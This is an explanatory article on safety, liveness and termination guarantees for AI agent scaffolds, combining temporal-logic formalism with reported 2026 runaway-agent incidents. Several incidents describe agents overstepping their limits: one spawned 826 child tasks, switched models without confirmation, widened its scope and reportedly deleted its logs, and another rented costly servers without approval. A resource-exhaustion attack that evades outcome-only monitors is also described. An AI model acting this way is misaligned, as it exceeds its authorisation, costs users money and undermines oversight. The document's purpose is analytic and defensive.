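# Liveness and termination guarantees for AI agent scaffolds

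## What do safety, liveness and termination mean for an agent?

An agent scaffold, which many engineers call a harness, is the conventional program around a language model. It calls the model repeatedly, runs the tools the model requests and controls when the work ends. The model itself only produces text, so every file edit and command goes through the scaffold. Liveness and termination guarantees are promises that the scaffold will keep making progress, answer its user, stay within its limits on time and money, and eventually stop. Computer scientists developed the vocabulary for such promises in the 1970s and 1980s, for programs that run several processes side by side. An agent adds a language model, whose next output nobody can predict from the source code.

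### The loop and who controls it

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's coding agent Claude Code, describes a short cycle. The scaffold sends the model the user's request, descriptions of the available tools and the conversation so far. The model replies with text, tool calls or both. The scaffold runs the calls and adds their results to the context, which is the text the model sees in the next cycle. The loop ends when the model replies without a tool call, and that reply goes to the user. In the guide's example, a user asks the agent to fix the failing tests for one file. The model runs the tests and gets three failures, reads two files, edits one and reruns the tests, then reports in plain text that all three pass. This cycle fits a common short definition, repeated in *Inference after coding agents* (2026), that an agent "runs tools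 in a loop to achieve a goal".

A turn is one model call together with the tool calls it requests, so the example took four turns. A run is one execution of an agent on one task. Other sources use "turn" differently. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an account of OpenAI's coding agent, uses it for everything between the user's message and the final answer, which can include hundreds of tool calls. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) uses it in much the same way and calls one model call with its tool calls a "step".

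In this loop, the model proposes next steps, while the scaffold, or harness, determines what the model sees, what it can do and how the state of the work persists, according to the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026). Joshi calls the model's reply "a request, not a decision" because the scaffold may run the requested call, refuse it or end the run.

O'Connor (2026), in *Self-Programmed Execution for Language Model Agents*, gives this division a mathematical form. An agentic machine has a set of states S, a prompt function p and a harness function h. In state x the model receives the prompt p(x) and returns a completion c. The harness function then computes

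h(x, c) = the next state, or **1**, or ↑

where **1** is a halting state and ↑ marks a computation that neither halts nor ever reaches another model call. The developer writes p and h before the run starts. The completions come from the model, which may answer the same prompt differently on different occasions.

A guarantee that rests on the scaffold alone has to hold for every possible sequence of completions c₁, c₂, c₃, …. Suppose a scaffold's harness function h returns **1** only when a reply contains no tool calls. If the model requests a tool every time, h never returns **1**, so the scaffold alone does not guarantee termination. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about a real loop that continues as long as the model's replies contain tool calls. The model may well stop requesting them, but such an exit is "not a deterministic bound". If the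 state also includes a turn counter and h returns **1** when the counter reaches thirty, every sequence of completions leads to **1**, provided that each evaluation of h finishes.

That proviso matters because the harness function h includes the tools. O'Connor's h is deterministic, but real tools often are not. A web search can return different results on different days, and a test that depends on timing can pass on one run and fail on the next. A realistic model of a scaffold treats tool results as unpredictable inputs, like the completions.

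O'Connor's self-programmed execution is an exception to the rule that the developer fixes the loop. The model's completion is itself the program that arranges the next model call, and the scaffold only evaluates it. Each new program begins with the previous one, so naive evaluation would repeat the old model call and loop forever. O'Connor's language, SPELL, avoids this by letting only the last expression of a program call the model or a tool. Six existing models, none of them trained for SPELL, each solved at least 12 of 32 tasks on a benchmark of terminal work, so the design is workable. Because there is no fixed loop, any limit on such an agent has to be in the runtime that evaluates its programs.

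### A repair agent

The definitions that follow use the example of a repair agent, which receives a code repository with a failing test suite and must make the suite pass. On each turn, the model edits code, runs the tests, hands part of the work to a subagent (a second agent that the scaffold starts), or reports that it is done. If the model reports success, the scaffold runs the suite itself. If the suite passes, the run ends as Solved. If it fails, the scaffold adds the output to the context and the loop continues. If the model instead reports failure, the run ends as GaveUp. If the scaffold cuts the run off, for instance at a turn limit, the run ends as Stopped.

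A state of this system records everything that can affect what happens next: the files, the context, the turn counter, the status of any subagent, and the end label if there is one. A run is a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats all runs as infinite, and extends a run that ends by repeating its last state forever. This lets one definition cover both programs that stop and programs that do not. A property is a set of such infinite sequences, and a program satisfies the property if every run it can produce is in the set.

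Work on agents often starts from finite sequences instead. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, defines an agent's plan as a finite list of actions and uses a temporal logic for finite traces. This works for checking the order of actions, such as whether authentication comes before data access, but it can't show whether an agent stops, because the definition already assumes that the plan ends.

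### Safety and liveness

In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) divided the properties one has to prove about a program into two kinds. A safety property states that something will not happen. Lamport's example was partial correctness, which means that a program started on correct input cannot stop without having produced the correct output. A liveness property states that something must happen, such as termination. In a later note on the paper, Lamport traces both terms to Petri nets, a graphical model of concurrent systems, where they have related but different meanings.

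"Something bad" and "something good" are loose terms, and eight years later Alpern and Schneider replaced them with conditions on sequences. Write σ for a run, σᵢ for its first i states, α for any finite sequence of states and β for any infinite one. P is a safety property if, for every σ,

σ ∉ P ⇒ there is an i such that, for every β, σᵢβ ∉ P.

In words, any run that violates P does so at an identifiable point, and no continuation can repair the violation. For the repair agent, "no edit touches a file outside the repository" is a safety property. Once the agent edits such a file, the violation stays in the record whatever the agent does next.

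P is a liveness property if

for every α there is a β such that αβ ∈ P.

A liveness property is a requirement that a run can still go on to satisfy after any finite beginning. "The run eventually ends" is a liveness property because, even after ten thousand turns, the next turn could end the run. Adding a limit turns this into a safety property. "The run ends within thirty turns" is observably violated if the run is still open after turn thirty. This difference determines which requirements a monitor can enforce while an agent runs.

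The continuation β can be any sequence of states, including ones the program could never produce, so whether a requirement is a liveness property depends only on the requirement. For example, "the suite eventually passes" is a liveness property even for an agent that lacks permission to edit files and will never satisfy it.

Alpern and Schneider argued that the definition of liveness could not be any looser. If some finite beginning had no acceptable continuation, that beginning would itself be a bad thing, and the property would be partly a safety property. They also considered stricter definitions. One of these, absolute liveness, requires every acceptable run to remain acceptable when it follows any finite beginning. The requirement "every request to a subagent eventually gets a reply" fails this test. A run with no requests and no replies satisfies the requirement, but if that run follows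 a beginning with one unanswered request, the request never gets a reply. Because absolute liveness would exclude a requirement that plainly belongs to liveness, they kept the more permissive definition.

Many useful requirements combine safety and liveness, such as "The agent edits only files inside the repository until the run reaches Solved, and it does reach Solved." Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property. Given a property P, let the safety property C contain all runs whose every finite beginning could still be extended to a run in P. C is the smallest safety property that contains P. Let the liveness property L contain every run except those that are in C but not in P. Every run in P is in both C and L, and every run in both C and L is in P, so their conjunction is exactly P.

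We still have to show that L is a liveness property. Suppose some finite beginning α had no continuation in L. Then every run that starts with α would be in C but not in P. If we remove those runs from C, what remains still contains P. It is also still a safety property, because the removal only adds "starts with α" to the list of visible violations. But it is smaller than C, which contradicts C being the smallest safety property that contains P, so no such α exists.

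By a companion theorem in the same paper, any property of a system with at least two states is the conjunction of two *liveness* properties. For example, "eventually the suite passes and keeps passing forever" and "eventually the suite fails and keeps failing forever" are both liveness properties. Any finite beginning of a run can be continued to satisfy either one, but no run satisfies both. A specification made up of individually harmless "eventually" requirements can therefore hide a prohibition or a contradiction.

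### Total correctness

The standard mixed property is total correctness: the program ends, and its result is correct. Alpern and Schneider (1986), in *Recognizing Safety and Liveness*, specify it with three conditions on states. *Pre* describes an acceptable start, *Done* holds once the program has terminated, and *Post* describes a correct result. For runs that start in a state where *Pre* holds, the two halves are:

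- partial correctness (safety): in every state, if *Done* holds then *Post* holds;
- termination (liveness): *Done* eventually holds.

Neither partial correctness nor termination is worth much alone. A program that loops for ever is partially correct, since it never delivers a wrong result, and a program that quits at once terminates. The two also need different proofs, as Alpern and Schneider showed for properties that a certain kind of finite automaton can express. A safety proof uses an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that every step preserves. A liveness proof needs a ranking function, a quantity that cannot fall for ever.

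For the repair agent, the two halves of the definition conflict. Let *Post* be "the suite passes". A run that ends as GaveUp or Stopped while the suite still fails violates partial correctness. A turn limit therefore guarantees termination, the liveness half, but allows runs that violate the safety half. Without the limit or the option of giving up, the agent could end only as Solved, so it would always satisfy the safety half, but whether a run ended would depend on the model.

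A scaffold can have both halves if its developer weakens *Post* to "the suite passes, or the end label is GaveUp or Stopped". The scaffold runs the tests itself, so no run is falsely labelled Solved, and the turn limit forces an end as long as every model call and tool call returns. This guarantee doesn't depend on the model's competence, but it no longer ensures that the program is repaired.

### Notation

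Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, proposed temporal logic as a language for reasoning about programs in which the order of events matters. The two main operators are G and F. G p means that p holds in every state of a run, and F p means that p holds in some state, now or later. Emerson and Lei, in *Modalities for Model Checking*, read them as "always p" and "sometimes p", and point out that a linear formula that specifies a program usually has an implicit "for all possible futures".

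A linear-time formula implicitly applies to all runs, so it cannot express that something is merely possible, as *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* explains. Branching-time logics make the choice between all runs and some run explicit. They represent the future as a tree, with a branch for each way the run could go, and put A ("on every path") or E ("on some path") before the temporal operator. Emerson and Halpern, in *“Sometimes” and “Not Never” Revisited*, compared the two families using CTL*, a language in which either path quantifier can precede any linear-time formula.

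In the examples below, *ended* is short for "Solved or GaveUp or Stopped".

| Notation | Meaning | Example for the repair agent |
|---|---|---|
| G p | p holds in every state of the run | G (Solved → suite passes): the label Solved is never false |
| F p | p holds in some state of the run | F *ended*: the run comes to an end |
| AG p | on every path, p holds in every state | AG (turns ≤ 30): no course of events exceeds thirty turns |
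| AF p | on every path, p holds eventually | AF *ended*: the run ends whatever the model replies |
| EF p | on some path, p holds eventually | EF Solved: at least one course of events leads to a repair |

The operators can be nested. G (request → F reply) means that every request to a subagent eventually gets a reply. AG EF Solved means that the agent never enters a state from which a repair is impossible. Deleting the only copy of the source code would violate this condition.

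Much of the difficulty with agents comes from the gap between the last two rows of the table. EF Solved is a weak guarantee, since a single lucky sequence of edits is enough to satisfy it. Users would like AF Solved, which requires a repair on every path. But on one path the model proposes a useless edit every time, and nothing in the scaffold's code rules that path out. Lamport met a similar problem in 1977 with runs in which the same process always gets to move. Such runs don't affect safety proofs, but one has to exclude them before proving liveness. This is usually done with a fairness assumption, which for an agent would have to be an assumption about the model.

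### How a run of the repair agent can go

Termination means that the run reaches some end state, written F *ended*, and completion means that it ends with the task done, written F Solved. Every run that completes also terminates, but a run that ends as GaveUp or Stopped terminates without completing.

Real scaffolds do not always distinguish stopping from completing the task. Anthropic's Claude Code kit attaches a result type to every finished loop. There are separate types for hitting the turn limit, hitting the spending limit and being interrupted by an error, while "success" means that the task finished normally. But the loop normally ends when the model replies without calling a tool, so "I could not find the bug" ends it in the same way as "all tests pass". A developer who wants "success" to mean that the task was completed has to add a check, which can run in a callback that the kit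 fires when the agent finishes. Bolin notes that the final message of a Codex loop may even be a follow-up question to the user.

A missing end label is worse than a vague one. Joshi asks that every run leave exactly one recorded end reason, because otherwise a run that finished and a run that died look alike. In a test of Crewroom, Joshi's own desktop harness, a model's reply broke off without a finish signal, and the harness displayed and stored the fragment as a complete answer. The label is also necessary under the convention of repeating a run's last state forever. Runs that have ended and runs that have frozen then both repeat their final state, and only the label in that state distinguishes them.

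The frozen run is a stall, meaning it is still open but takes no further steps. The repair agent stalls if the test command waits for a keypress, or if the model provider accepts a request and never replies. An outside observer can't tell a stall from a slow run, because the reply could still arrive.

In a deadlock, every remaining participant is waiting for another. Suppose the repair agent asks a subagent to rewrite a module and waits for the result, while the subagent asks the repair agent which of two interfaces to keep and waits for the answer. Neither can ever proceed. Alpern and Schneider classify freedom from deadlock as a safety property, because a deadlock occurs at a definite point and cannot be undone afterward.

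In a livelock, the participants keep acting but the task gets no nearer to its end. For example, the repair agent changes a date format, which fixes one test and breaks another, then changes it back on the next turn, and so on without end. A scaffold that searched for an exact repetition of an earlier state would find none, because the context grows with each turn even while the files alternate between two versions. Freedom from livelock is a liveness property because the run can still succeed at any point, since the next edit could be the right one. A limit of thirty turns would end this run as Stopped, but it would not end the stall or the deadlock, because the counter rises only when a turn completes.

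## How do agents run away or stall in practice?

During 2026, users and security firms described agents that made thousands of paid calls without a result, started hundreds of helpers, or repeatedly checked whether a job was done. Many of these were runaway loops, meaning repeated model calls, tool calls or handoffs that no effective limit covers. Most cases rest on one company's or one user's account, and some of the people affected calculated the cost themselves from local logs, so how the agents failed is better established than how much money they spent. The agents failed because they kept retrying broken tools, started helpers without a limit, pursued goals with no clear end, waited indefinitely, or stopped too early.

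### Failed tools that an agent keeps retrying

An unnamed financial-services company used an agent to reconcile anomalies in its accounting ledger. When the agent reached a corrupted null value (a marker for an empty field), the formatting tool it called to handle the record failed. The agent then repeatedly tried to force a correction, making a new burst of paid calls each time. In under an hour, it made more than 15,000 calls and ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges. It also disrupted live transactions because it had write access to the billing databases. Churchill's *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (2026) reports these details and attributes the case to *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. Pogorelec's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) gives the same sum in its headline.

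Churchill does not say who noticed the loop or what stopped it. Churchill thinks the agent needed a ceiling on spending and call rate that would halt it, and a rule that a failed tool ends the attempt and brings in a human. A spending alert would have come too late for a run this short. The figures work out to an average of at most about $3.30 a call, so a limit of 200 calls would have ended the run at under $700. They also work out to more than four calls a second. Since a single model call often takes several seconds, the agent was probably making many calls at once, and a limit on turns alone might not have held the cost down.

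Retrying a failed tool call is often the right response. If a web service fails one time in five and the failures are independent, the probability that five attempts all fail is 0.2⁵, or about one in three thousand. If the input itself is broken, every attempt fails. The scaffold may see a similar error message in both cases. Telling them apart is even harder with an agent, because the model can vary each attempt slightly, so the calls may not look like repeats.

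On June 25, 2026, developers using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reported that a single message could use up their whole allowance. OpenAI reset users' allowances twice within 48 hours and published its findings on June 30, according to 虎嗅网's *Codex额度异常消耗致48小时内两次重置，OpenAI修复并发放重置卡* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news site. OpenAI found that several faults together caused the problem. Automatic code reviews ran too often, background tasks retried repeatedly, a fault in how Codex split up tasks created extra subtasks, and the usage counter was partly wrong. OpenAI rolled back the changes responsible. This is stronger evidence about mechanisms than most of the other cases because the company that runs the scaffold identified the causes itself.

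### Helpers that start without a limit

The most expensive case of 2026 in this group is also one of the least certain. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs*, reports that on July 10 a Codex user asked the agent to check a product module's user interface. The agent started 826 child tasks and switched from GPT-5.5 to a more capable model, GPT-5.6 Sol/Ultra, without asking the user to confirm either step. The work spread from the interface to back-end systems, login, audits and release. The user had no spending cap or alerts, and the client, an alpha build, had no limit on steps or on levels of child tasks. The spending had reached an estimated $78,000 by the time someone noticed it.

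That figure is an estimate and rests on this one account. The agent reportedly deleted most of its logs, and the roughly 2,550 threads that the user recovered contain only metadata, so nobody can retrace what the tasks did. Cross also dates the start of OpenAI's autumn training pause to September 27, a week later than OpenAI does in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Local counters show about 147.9 billion tokens for one cluster of 104 child tasks, but such counters can add the whole context again at every call, so they are weak evidence of what the provider charged.

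The mechanism is plausible whatever the true cost was, since the task-splitting fault that OpenAI confirmed in June was of the same kind. Spawning also grows much faster than a loop does. If every task starts b others, down to a depth of d generations, the number of helpers is

b + b² + … + bᵈ.

If each task starts b = 9 helpers and the nesting is d = 3 levels deep, the total is 9 + 81 + 729 = 819 helpers. A limit on helpers per task therefore does not limit the total unless the scaffold also limits the depth. A turn limit that restarts for each helper has the same weakness. At 30 turns per agent, 826 child tasks could use about 25,000 turns.

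### Goals with no clear end

The repair agent's goal is a passing test suite, which the scaffold can check. A request to "validate the interface" has no such check, and few requests state how much the result may cost. The Codex run above grew partly for this reason. Cross attributes the growth to a failure of scope control, in which the agent treated the prompt as permission for any work that might serve the goal.

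In May 2026, someone set an agent to scan DN42, a network that hobbyists use to practise running internet infrastructure. The agent rented five Amazon cloud servers, each with 48 virtual processors, for a job that a server at $5 to $10 a month could have handled. There was no spending limit, and no human had to approve the servers. The bill reached $6,531.30 within 24 hours, though Amazon later reduced it to $1,894, according to Cross (2026), in *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network*. An agent can run up such a bill without looping, because a rented server costs money by the hour whether or not the agent takes another turn. A limit on turns would therefore not cap the bill, and ending the run would not stop the charges unless the scaffold also shut the servers down.

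Sometimes the user contributes to an agent's runaway spending. Lichtenberg (2026), in *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens*, describes how Branden Jenkins, head of the software company Maxio, spent a weekend writing code with an agent, partly from his phone. He paid through a token wallet that added $1,000 from his card whenever it ran out, and he discovered the cost when he checked his usage dashboard. Jenkins blamed his choice of models, the agent's mistakes, and long exchanges in which he kept approving suggestions until he reached something he did not want. He was prompting the agent himself, so this was not an unattended loop, and the sum was small.

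A prepaid wallet normally works as a budget, because spending stops when the money runs out. But this wallet refilled automatically, so total spending after n refills could reach (n + 1) × $1,000, and nothing limited the number of refills. Many of Jenkins's staff had limits and needed approval to exceed them, but he had exempted himself.

Another user had set limits, but the work continued past them. *My codex session hit its subscription limit* (2026), a post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes ten Codex sessions with instructions to keep working until their batches were complete. One session stopped when it exhausted its subscription allowance, but work it had started continued through a separately billed route that the instructions had not ruled out, costing roughly $453 in one day. The user's organization had configured a monthly spending limit of $600, yet the July bill came to $812.47.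 Codex's own request log showed none of the paid calls, and the user found them only on the billing dashboard. This is one user's account, but it is detailed and supported by a billing export.

### Waiting that never ends

A stalled agent takes no turns, so it should cost little. In practice, a scaffold can turn the stall into a livelock by calling the model repeatedly to ask whether the wait is over. Relux Works' *Why Codex burns a weekly limit in a day*, a software studio's analysis from September 2026, explains why this is expensive. The scaffold sends the entire context with every call, so the cost of a wait is roughly

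number of checks × tokens in the context,

even if each check only reads the last few lines of a log.

The studio's own agent was waiting for its child agents to finish. It ran in Codex's goal mode, which starts the model again 0.03 seconds after each turn while the goal is open. Goal mode treated waiting as legitimate only if the model had polled a live process. Codex had a pausing tool, but by default it was available only to GPT-6 Astra, and the studio was using another model. In 48 minutes, the scaffold launched 173 continuations, each of which reread between 120,000 and 470,000 tokens. Even at the lower figure, the total is about 21 million tokens. The run ended when the model provider refused further requests. The scaffold lacked a pause between continuations and a budget for the goal.

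Instead of polling, an agent can end its turn and wait for a notification. The scaffold makes no model calls until the child agents finish, then starts one new turn. However, the notification may never arrive.

A case from July 2026 looks more like a fault in the scaffold than in the agent. A user of Codex on Windows analysed local logs and published the results on OpenAI's forum as *GPT-5.6* (2026). The sessions were supposed to generate images, but they kept polling for the state of the images and never reached the generation step. Meanwhile, the client restarted sessions and compacted their contexts, replacing the conversation with a shorter summary. The logs show 399 compactions in one day, with several sessions compacting 13 or 14 times within the same minute. About 25,660 calls produced no image, and the activity ended when the user's allowance ran out, less than 16 hours after it was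 renewed. The logs contained no authentication, quota, rate-limit or image-generation error.

Nobody else has checked this analysis, and it contains errors. The user first described 9.31 billion tokens of traffic as billed, then corrected this because 97.9% of it was cached text that the client had resent. The post also says that one session started 76 times in 29.3 hours, "about once every 5.5 minutes", but those numbers give one start every 23 minutes. The pattern still matters for monitor design because each individual call succeeded, so a monitor that counts errors would have reported a healthy system. The user asked OpenAI whether any circuit breaker (a control that halts a process after repeated trouble) existed for a session with thousands of calls and no results.

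### Stopping too early, and how often each failure happens

Agents can also stop too early, which costs less than running too long and gets less attention. A reply without a tool call usually ends the loop, so if a repair agent's model writes "Next I will fix the date parser" but doesn't request the edit, the agent stops with the test suite still failing. Goal mode guards against this by starting the model again, but the same restarts produced the endless checking in the studio's logs. Preventing early stops generally makes an agent more likely to run too long, unless the scaffold can independently check whether the task is done.

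*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan, Yang et al., 2025) measured both kinds of failure in more than 1,600 records of runs from seven multi-agent frameworks. These included ChatDev and MetaGPT, which imitate a software company with agents in different roles. The underlying models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Expert annotators derived fourteen failure modes from 150 runs and refined the definitions until independent annotators agreed well, with a kappa of 0.88. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. OpenAI's o1 model then applied the definitions to the full collection. Its labels matched the human labels less closely, with a kappa of 0.77.

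The fourteen modes fall into three groups. Faults in the design of the system made up about 44% of the recorded failures, misalignment between the agents about 32%, and faults in checking the result about 24%. Three of the modes concern stopping:

| Failure mode | What it means | What it would look like in the repair agent | Share of recorded failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step repetition | The agents needlessly redo steps they have already completed | The model reads the same two files again on every turn | about 16% |
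| Unaware of termination conditions | The agents do not recognize that they should stop | The suite passes, and the model goes on editing | about 12% |
| Premature termination | The agents stop before they have met the objective | The model reports success after fixing one of three tests | about 6% |

Agents in these systems ran too long much more often than they stopped too soon. Step repetition was the most common of the fourteen failure modes. Together with unawareness of termination conditions, it accounts for about 28% of recorded failures, more than four times the share of premature termination.

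The table shows shares of failures, and one run can contain several failures, so it does not mean that 16% of runs got stuck. The collection also cannot show how often a run would have continued forever, because every recorded and labelled run had already ended. Repetition therefore appears in the data mainly as wasted work. The shares also depend on which frameworks were chosen. In a team of agents that talk to one another, it may be unclear which agent is responsible for ending the conversation, whereas a single agent in a simple loop has an obvious exit.

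The models in that study are now well over a year old, and agents built on their successors often complete tasks that would take a skilled person a day. Repetition may well have become rarer per turn, but runs have become longer, so a rare fault has more chances to occur. If each turn has an independent 0.1% chance of starting an unrecoverable loop, a thirty-turn run gets stuck about 3% of the time and a thousand-turn run about 63% of the time.

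Counts for 2026 models are narrower and measure something else. Relux Works examined 3,808 of its own sessions from July to September 2026. The 52 sessions (1.4%) that used goal mode consumed half of all 59.2 billion input tokens. An hour of waiting in such a session used between 83 and 188 million tokens, and Relux Works estimates that half a million could have been enough. The logs come from one company and remain unpublished. People also tend to choose goal mode for their largest jobs, so part of that half was surely useful work. Still, the count suggests that a few sessions can account for a large share of token use, in which case an average over all sessions is a poor guide to the risk of any one of them.

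To study how common runaway loops are, Hou and colleagues searched scaffold source code for loops that lack an effective bound. This method finds loops that could run away, whereas incident reports and run records show loops that did.

### Deliberate exhaustion

None of the cases so far involved an attacker, but someone can also run up a large bill on purpose. Security specialists call this denial of wallet, by analogy with denial of service. The target stays online, but its owner pays for large amounts of useless work. Citing the security company Forcepoint, Cross notes in the article on the $78,000 run that one legitimate-looking request can set off hundreds of operations, each too small to trigger a rate limit.

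OWASP, a non-profit organization that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, covers this under the name "unbounded consumption". The 2025 edition of its list for language-model applications ranked the category tenth and described it as applications allowing excessive and uncontrolled use of a model, which can lead to denial of service, financial loss and degraded service. The category rose to sixth in the 2026 edition, according to Capstone Technologies Group's *AI Agents Trigger Runaway Costs for Enterprises Running Automated Workflows*, a page from an IT services company. The rise is consistent with the year's events, although the ranking doesn't measure how often incidents occur. The name also fits accidents, because the weakness is the missing limit, whether or not anyone exploits it deliberately.

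*Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) demonstrates an attack that deliberately exhausts resources without any visible failure, because the agent still completes its tasks correctly. The attack works through the agent's tools and spreads the extra work over many turns. In tests with six language models on two standard tool-use benchmarks, it raised the cost of a query by up to 658 times, and some runs grew beyond 60,000 tokens. It also cut the speed of other jobs on the same hardware by about half.

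The "max tokens" of the title is a common setting that limits the length of a single model response. It's a poor defence here, because it limits each response but not their number. Suppose that a run begins with a context of c tokens, that every turn adds at most m tokens, and that the scaffold sends the full context each time. Over k turns, the model reads at most

kc + m·k(k − 1)/2

tokens. The second term grows with the square of the number of turns. With c = 2,000 and m = 1,000, a run of three turns reads up to 9,000 tokens and a run of sixty turns up to 1.89 million, or 210 times as many, although no single turn adds more than 1,000. Discounts for cached text lower the price of rereading, but the total still rises faster than the number of turns. A limit has to apply to the whole run, including its helpers, if it is to contain this kind of growth, and how to build one is a question about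 budgets.

Monitors that check only outcomes have a different weakness. Many developers test an agent by comparing its final answer, or the final state of the files, with what they expected. A run whose cost the attack has inflated still passes such a test. It terminates with a correct result, which satisfies both halves of total correctness, but it violates a separate safety property, such as "the run never costs more than five dollars". A monitor could detect the violation during the run by tracking the running cost, but the final answer contains no trace of it.

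## How can "the agent finishes its task" be stated precisely?

Checking that an agent finishes its task requires a definition of finishing. In *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems*, Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik (2025) wrote thirty requirements in temporal logic for a system in which one agent hands work to others. Half of them are response properties of the form AG(p → AF q), which means that on every path, whenever p holds, q holds then or later. A response property can express that an agent finishes its task, but it is easy to write one that no real system can satisfy, or one that a useless agent satisfies.

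### A host agent and its sub-tasks

The thirty requirements belong to two models. The first describes the host agent, which deals with the user. It has eight components: the other agents, the external entities (those agents plus any tools), the user's tasks, a registry, a core, an orchestrator, a communication layer and a set of states. In the paper's example, a user asks a financial planner to create a budget and invest $1,000. The core, built around a language model, works out what the user wants, looks in the registry for agents and tools with suitable skills, and draws up a plan. The plan is a graph of sub-tasks with no cycles, in which an arrow from one sub-task to another means the second must wait for the first. In the example, a data agent gathers market data, a planning agent calculates the risk and a transaction agent makes the investment. The orchestrator starts the sub-tasks in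 order and combines their results, and the communication layer carries the calls.

The second model follows a single sub-task through eleven states. The sub-task starts as CREATED. If it depends on others, it waits in AWAITING DEPENDENCY and then becomes READY. It then moves to IN PROGRESS, passing through DISPATCHING first if an outside agent or tool will do the work. Success leads to COMPLETED. A failed attempt leads to FAILED, from which the system can retry (RETRY SCHEDULED) or pick another helper (FALLBACK SELECTED). If every recovery fails, the whole sub-task ends in ERROR. The user or a helper can also end it as CANCELED.

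### Eventually and possibly

The table gives the main requirements about finishing, with the formulas slightly shortened.

| In plain words | Formula |
|---|---|
| Every request from the user eventually gets a response | AG(Req → AF Resp) |
| Every invoked sub-task eventually returns a result | AG(invoke → AF result) |
| Every call to another agent eventually gets a response | AG(agent call → AF agent response) |
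| Every call to a tool server eventually gets a response | AG(tool call → AF tool response) |
| Every sub-task eventually ends as COMPLETED, ERROR or CANCELED | AG(CREATED → AF *final state*) |
| A response to the user is possible | EF Resp |

Response properties form chains. If p always leads to q and q always leads to r, then p always leads to r. Allegrini and colleagues list most of the links between a request and its answer. A request leads to a clear statement of what the user wants, then to a plan, then to the start of every sub-task. Each started sub-task leads to a result, and a full set of results leads to a combined one. They give no property for the last link, from the combined result to the reply, although it involves another model call. The chain holds only if every link holds on every path, so one unreliable helper can break it.

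The last row of the table, EF Resp, is much weaker, since a planner that replied on one path and crashed on all the others would satisfy it. The paper describes this property as "always possible", but that would be AG EF Resp, which requires that some path still leads to a reply from every state the system can enter. Suppose the host agent can permanently lose its connection to the user. EF Resp holds because a reply is possible at the start, but AG EF Resp fails because no reply is possible after the loss.

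Even AG EF Resp does not guarantee a reply. Suppose a host agent retries the same broken sub-task forever. It could give up and reply at any moment, so a reply is always possible, but none ever comes. AF Resp rules out this run.

### Testing the formulas

Allegrini and colleagues state their properties as formulas but leave checking them against code to future work. Checking a few awkward runs by hand already shows that some of the formulas need correcting.

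The requirement that every invoked sub-task eventually returns a result can fail however carefully the developer wrote the host agent. If the server behind the data agent accepts a call, then loses power and never comes back, no result arrives. The host agent can meet the requirement if an error or a timeout counts as a result, because it can start a timer with each call and record "timed out" when the timer expires. The paper mostly supports this reading, since its communication layer returns "results or errors" and its discussion of fairness treats a timeout as the end of an outside call. However, its description of the tool-call property says that calls eventually "succeed", which the formula does not require and no scaffold could guarantee.

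If timeouts count as results, every sub-task can have a result even if they all timed out and there is nothing to combine. A timeout also does not show that the work failed. If the transaction agent made the investment and only its confirmation got lost, a retry would invest the money twice.

Properties that are reasonable on their own can also conflict when they apply to the same run. Suppose the data agent's sub-task ends in ERROR, which is permanent. A sub-task may start only after the ones it depends on have completed, so the risk calculation can never start. The host agent may reply to the user only after every sub-task in the plan has started, so it is not allowed to reply. But every request must eventually get a response. The host agent therefore has no permitted way to tell its user that the market data are unavailable. It could draw up a new plan without the risk calculation, but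 none of the thirty properties requires it to. A simpler repair is to allow a reply once every sub-task has either started or can no longer start.

Cancellation causes a similar conflict. One property requires every sub-task in DISPATCHING to eventually reach IN PROGRESS. But if the user cancels a sub-task during dispatch, another property keeps it in CANCELED permanently, so it never reaches IN PROGRESS. The corresponding property for FALLBACK SELECTED allows CANCELED as a next state, and allowing it in the DISPATCHING property too would fix the conflict.

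Finally, AG(Req → AF Resp) does not specify which request a response answers. If a user sends ten requests and then gets one response, every request has a response after it, so the formula holds. The paper's model defines a task as a request paired with its response, so each request should presumably get its own. To express that, a developer has to number the requests and require a response with the matching number.

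### Satisfying a requirement without doing the work

A system can satisfy a response property without ever responding. *LASA* (2025), a paper on checking the security of computer chips, gives the example "every request is eventually followed by a grant", which is true of any system where no request is sent. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) describes a common test, which counts a formula as vacuous in one of its parts if any other formula could replace that part without changing whether the whole holds. For example, a host agent with an empty registry never invokes an outside helper, so AG(invoke → AF result) is true of its outside calls and stays true whatever formula replaces "result". The property therefore gives no information about how this host agent handles results.

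An agent that gives up at once passes this test. Suppose a host agent answers every request with "I could not do this." It satisfies AG(Req → AF Resp) because a refusal counts as a response. The satisfaction is not vacuous, because the formula would fail if Resp were replaced with something that never happens. A vacuity check can find a requirement that never applies, but not one that is too easy to meet.

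One remedy is to specify when the agent may refuse. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) does this in a planning system for agents that use tools. Each reusable part of a plan has a contract under which it either completes the request or safely denies it. A plan ends in an accepting state, meaning the task is done, or a halting state, meaning the agent cannot safely continue. In a simplified airline example, the agent may cancel a reservation only within 24 hours of booking. The plan looks up the reservation and computes its age. It cancels the reservation if the booking is recent enough, and otherwise ends in the halting state NOT_PERMITTED with the reservation unchanged.

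In such a plan, a refusal depends on the age of the booking rather than the model's judgement. The model carrying out the plan can still depart from it unless a strict mode is on. Conditions on refusal need not make an agent less useful. In tests on 207 tasks, He and colleagues found no policy violations, and the average success rate was 1.7 times that of the best competing methods. These results reflect the whole system, including a monitor that blocks forbidden calls, so they do not show how much the contracts alone contribute.

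### A specification for the repair agent

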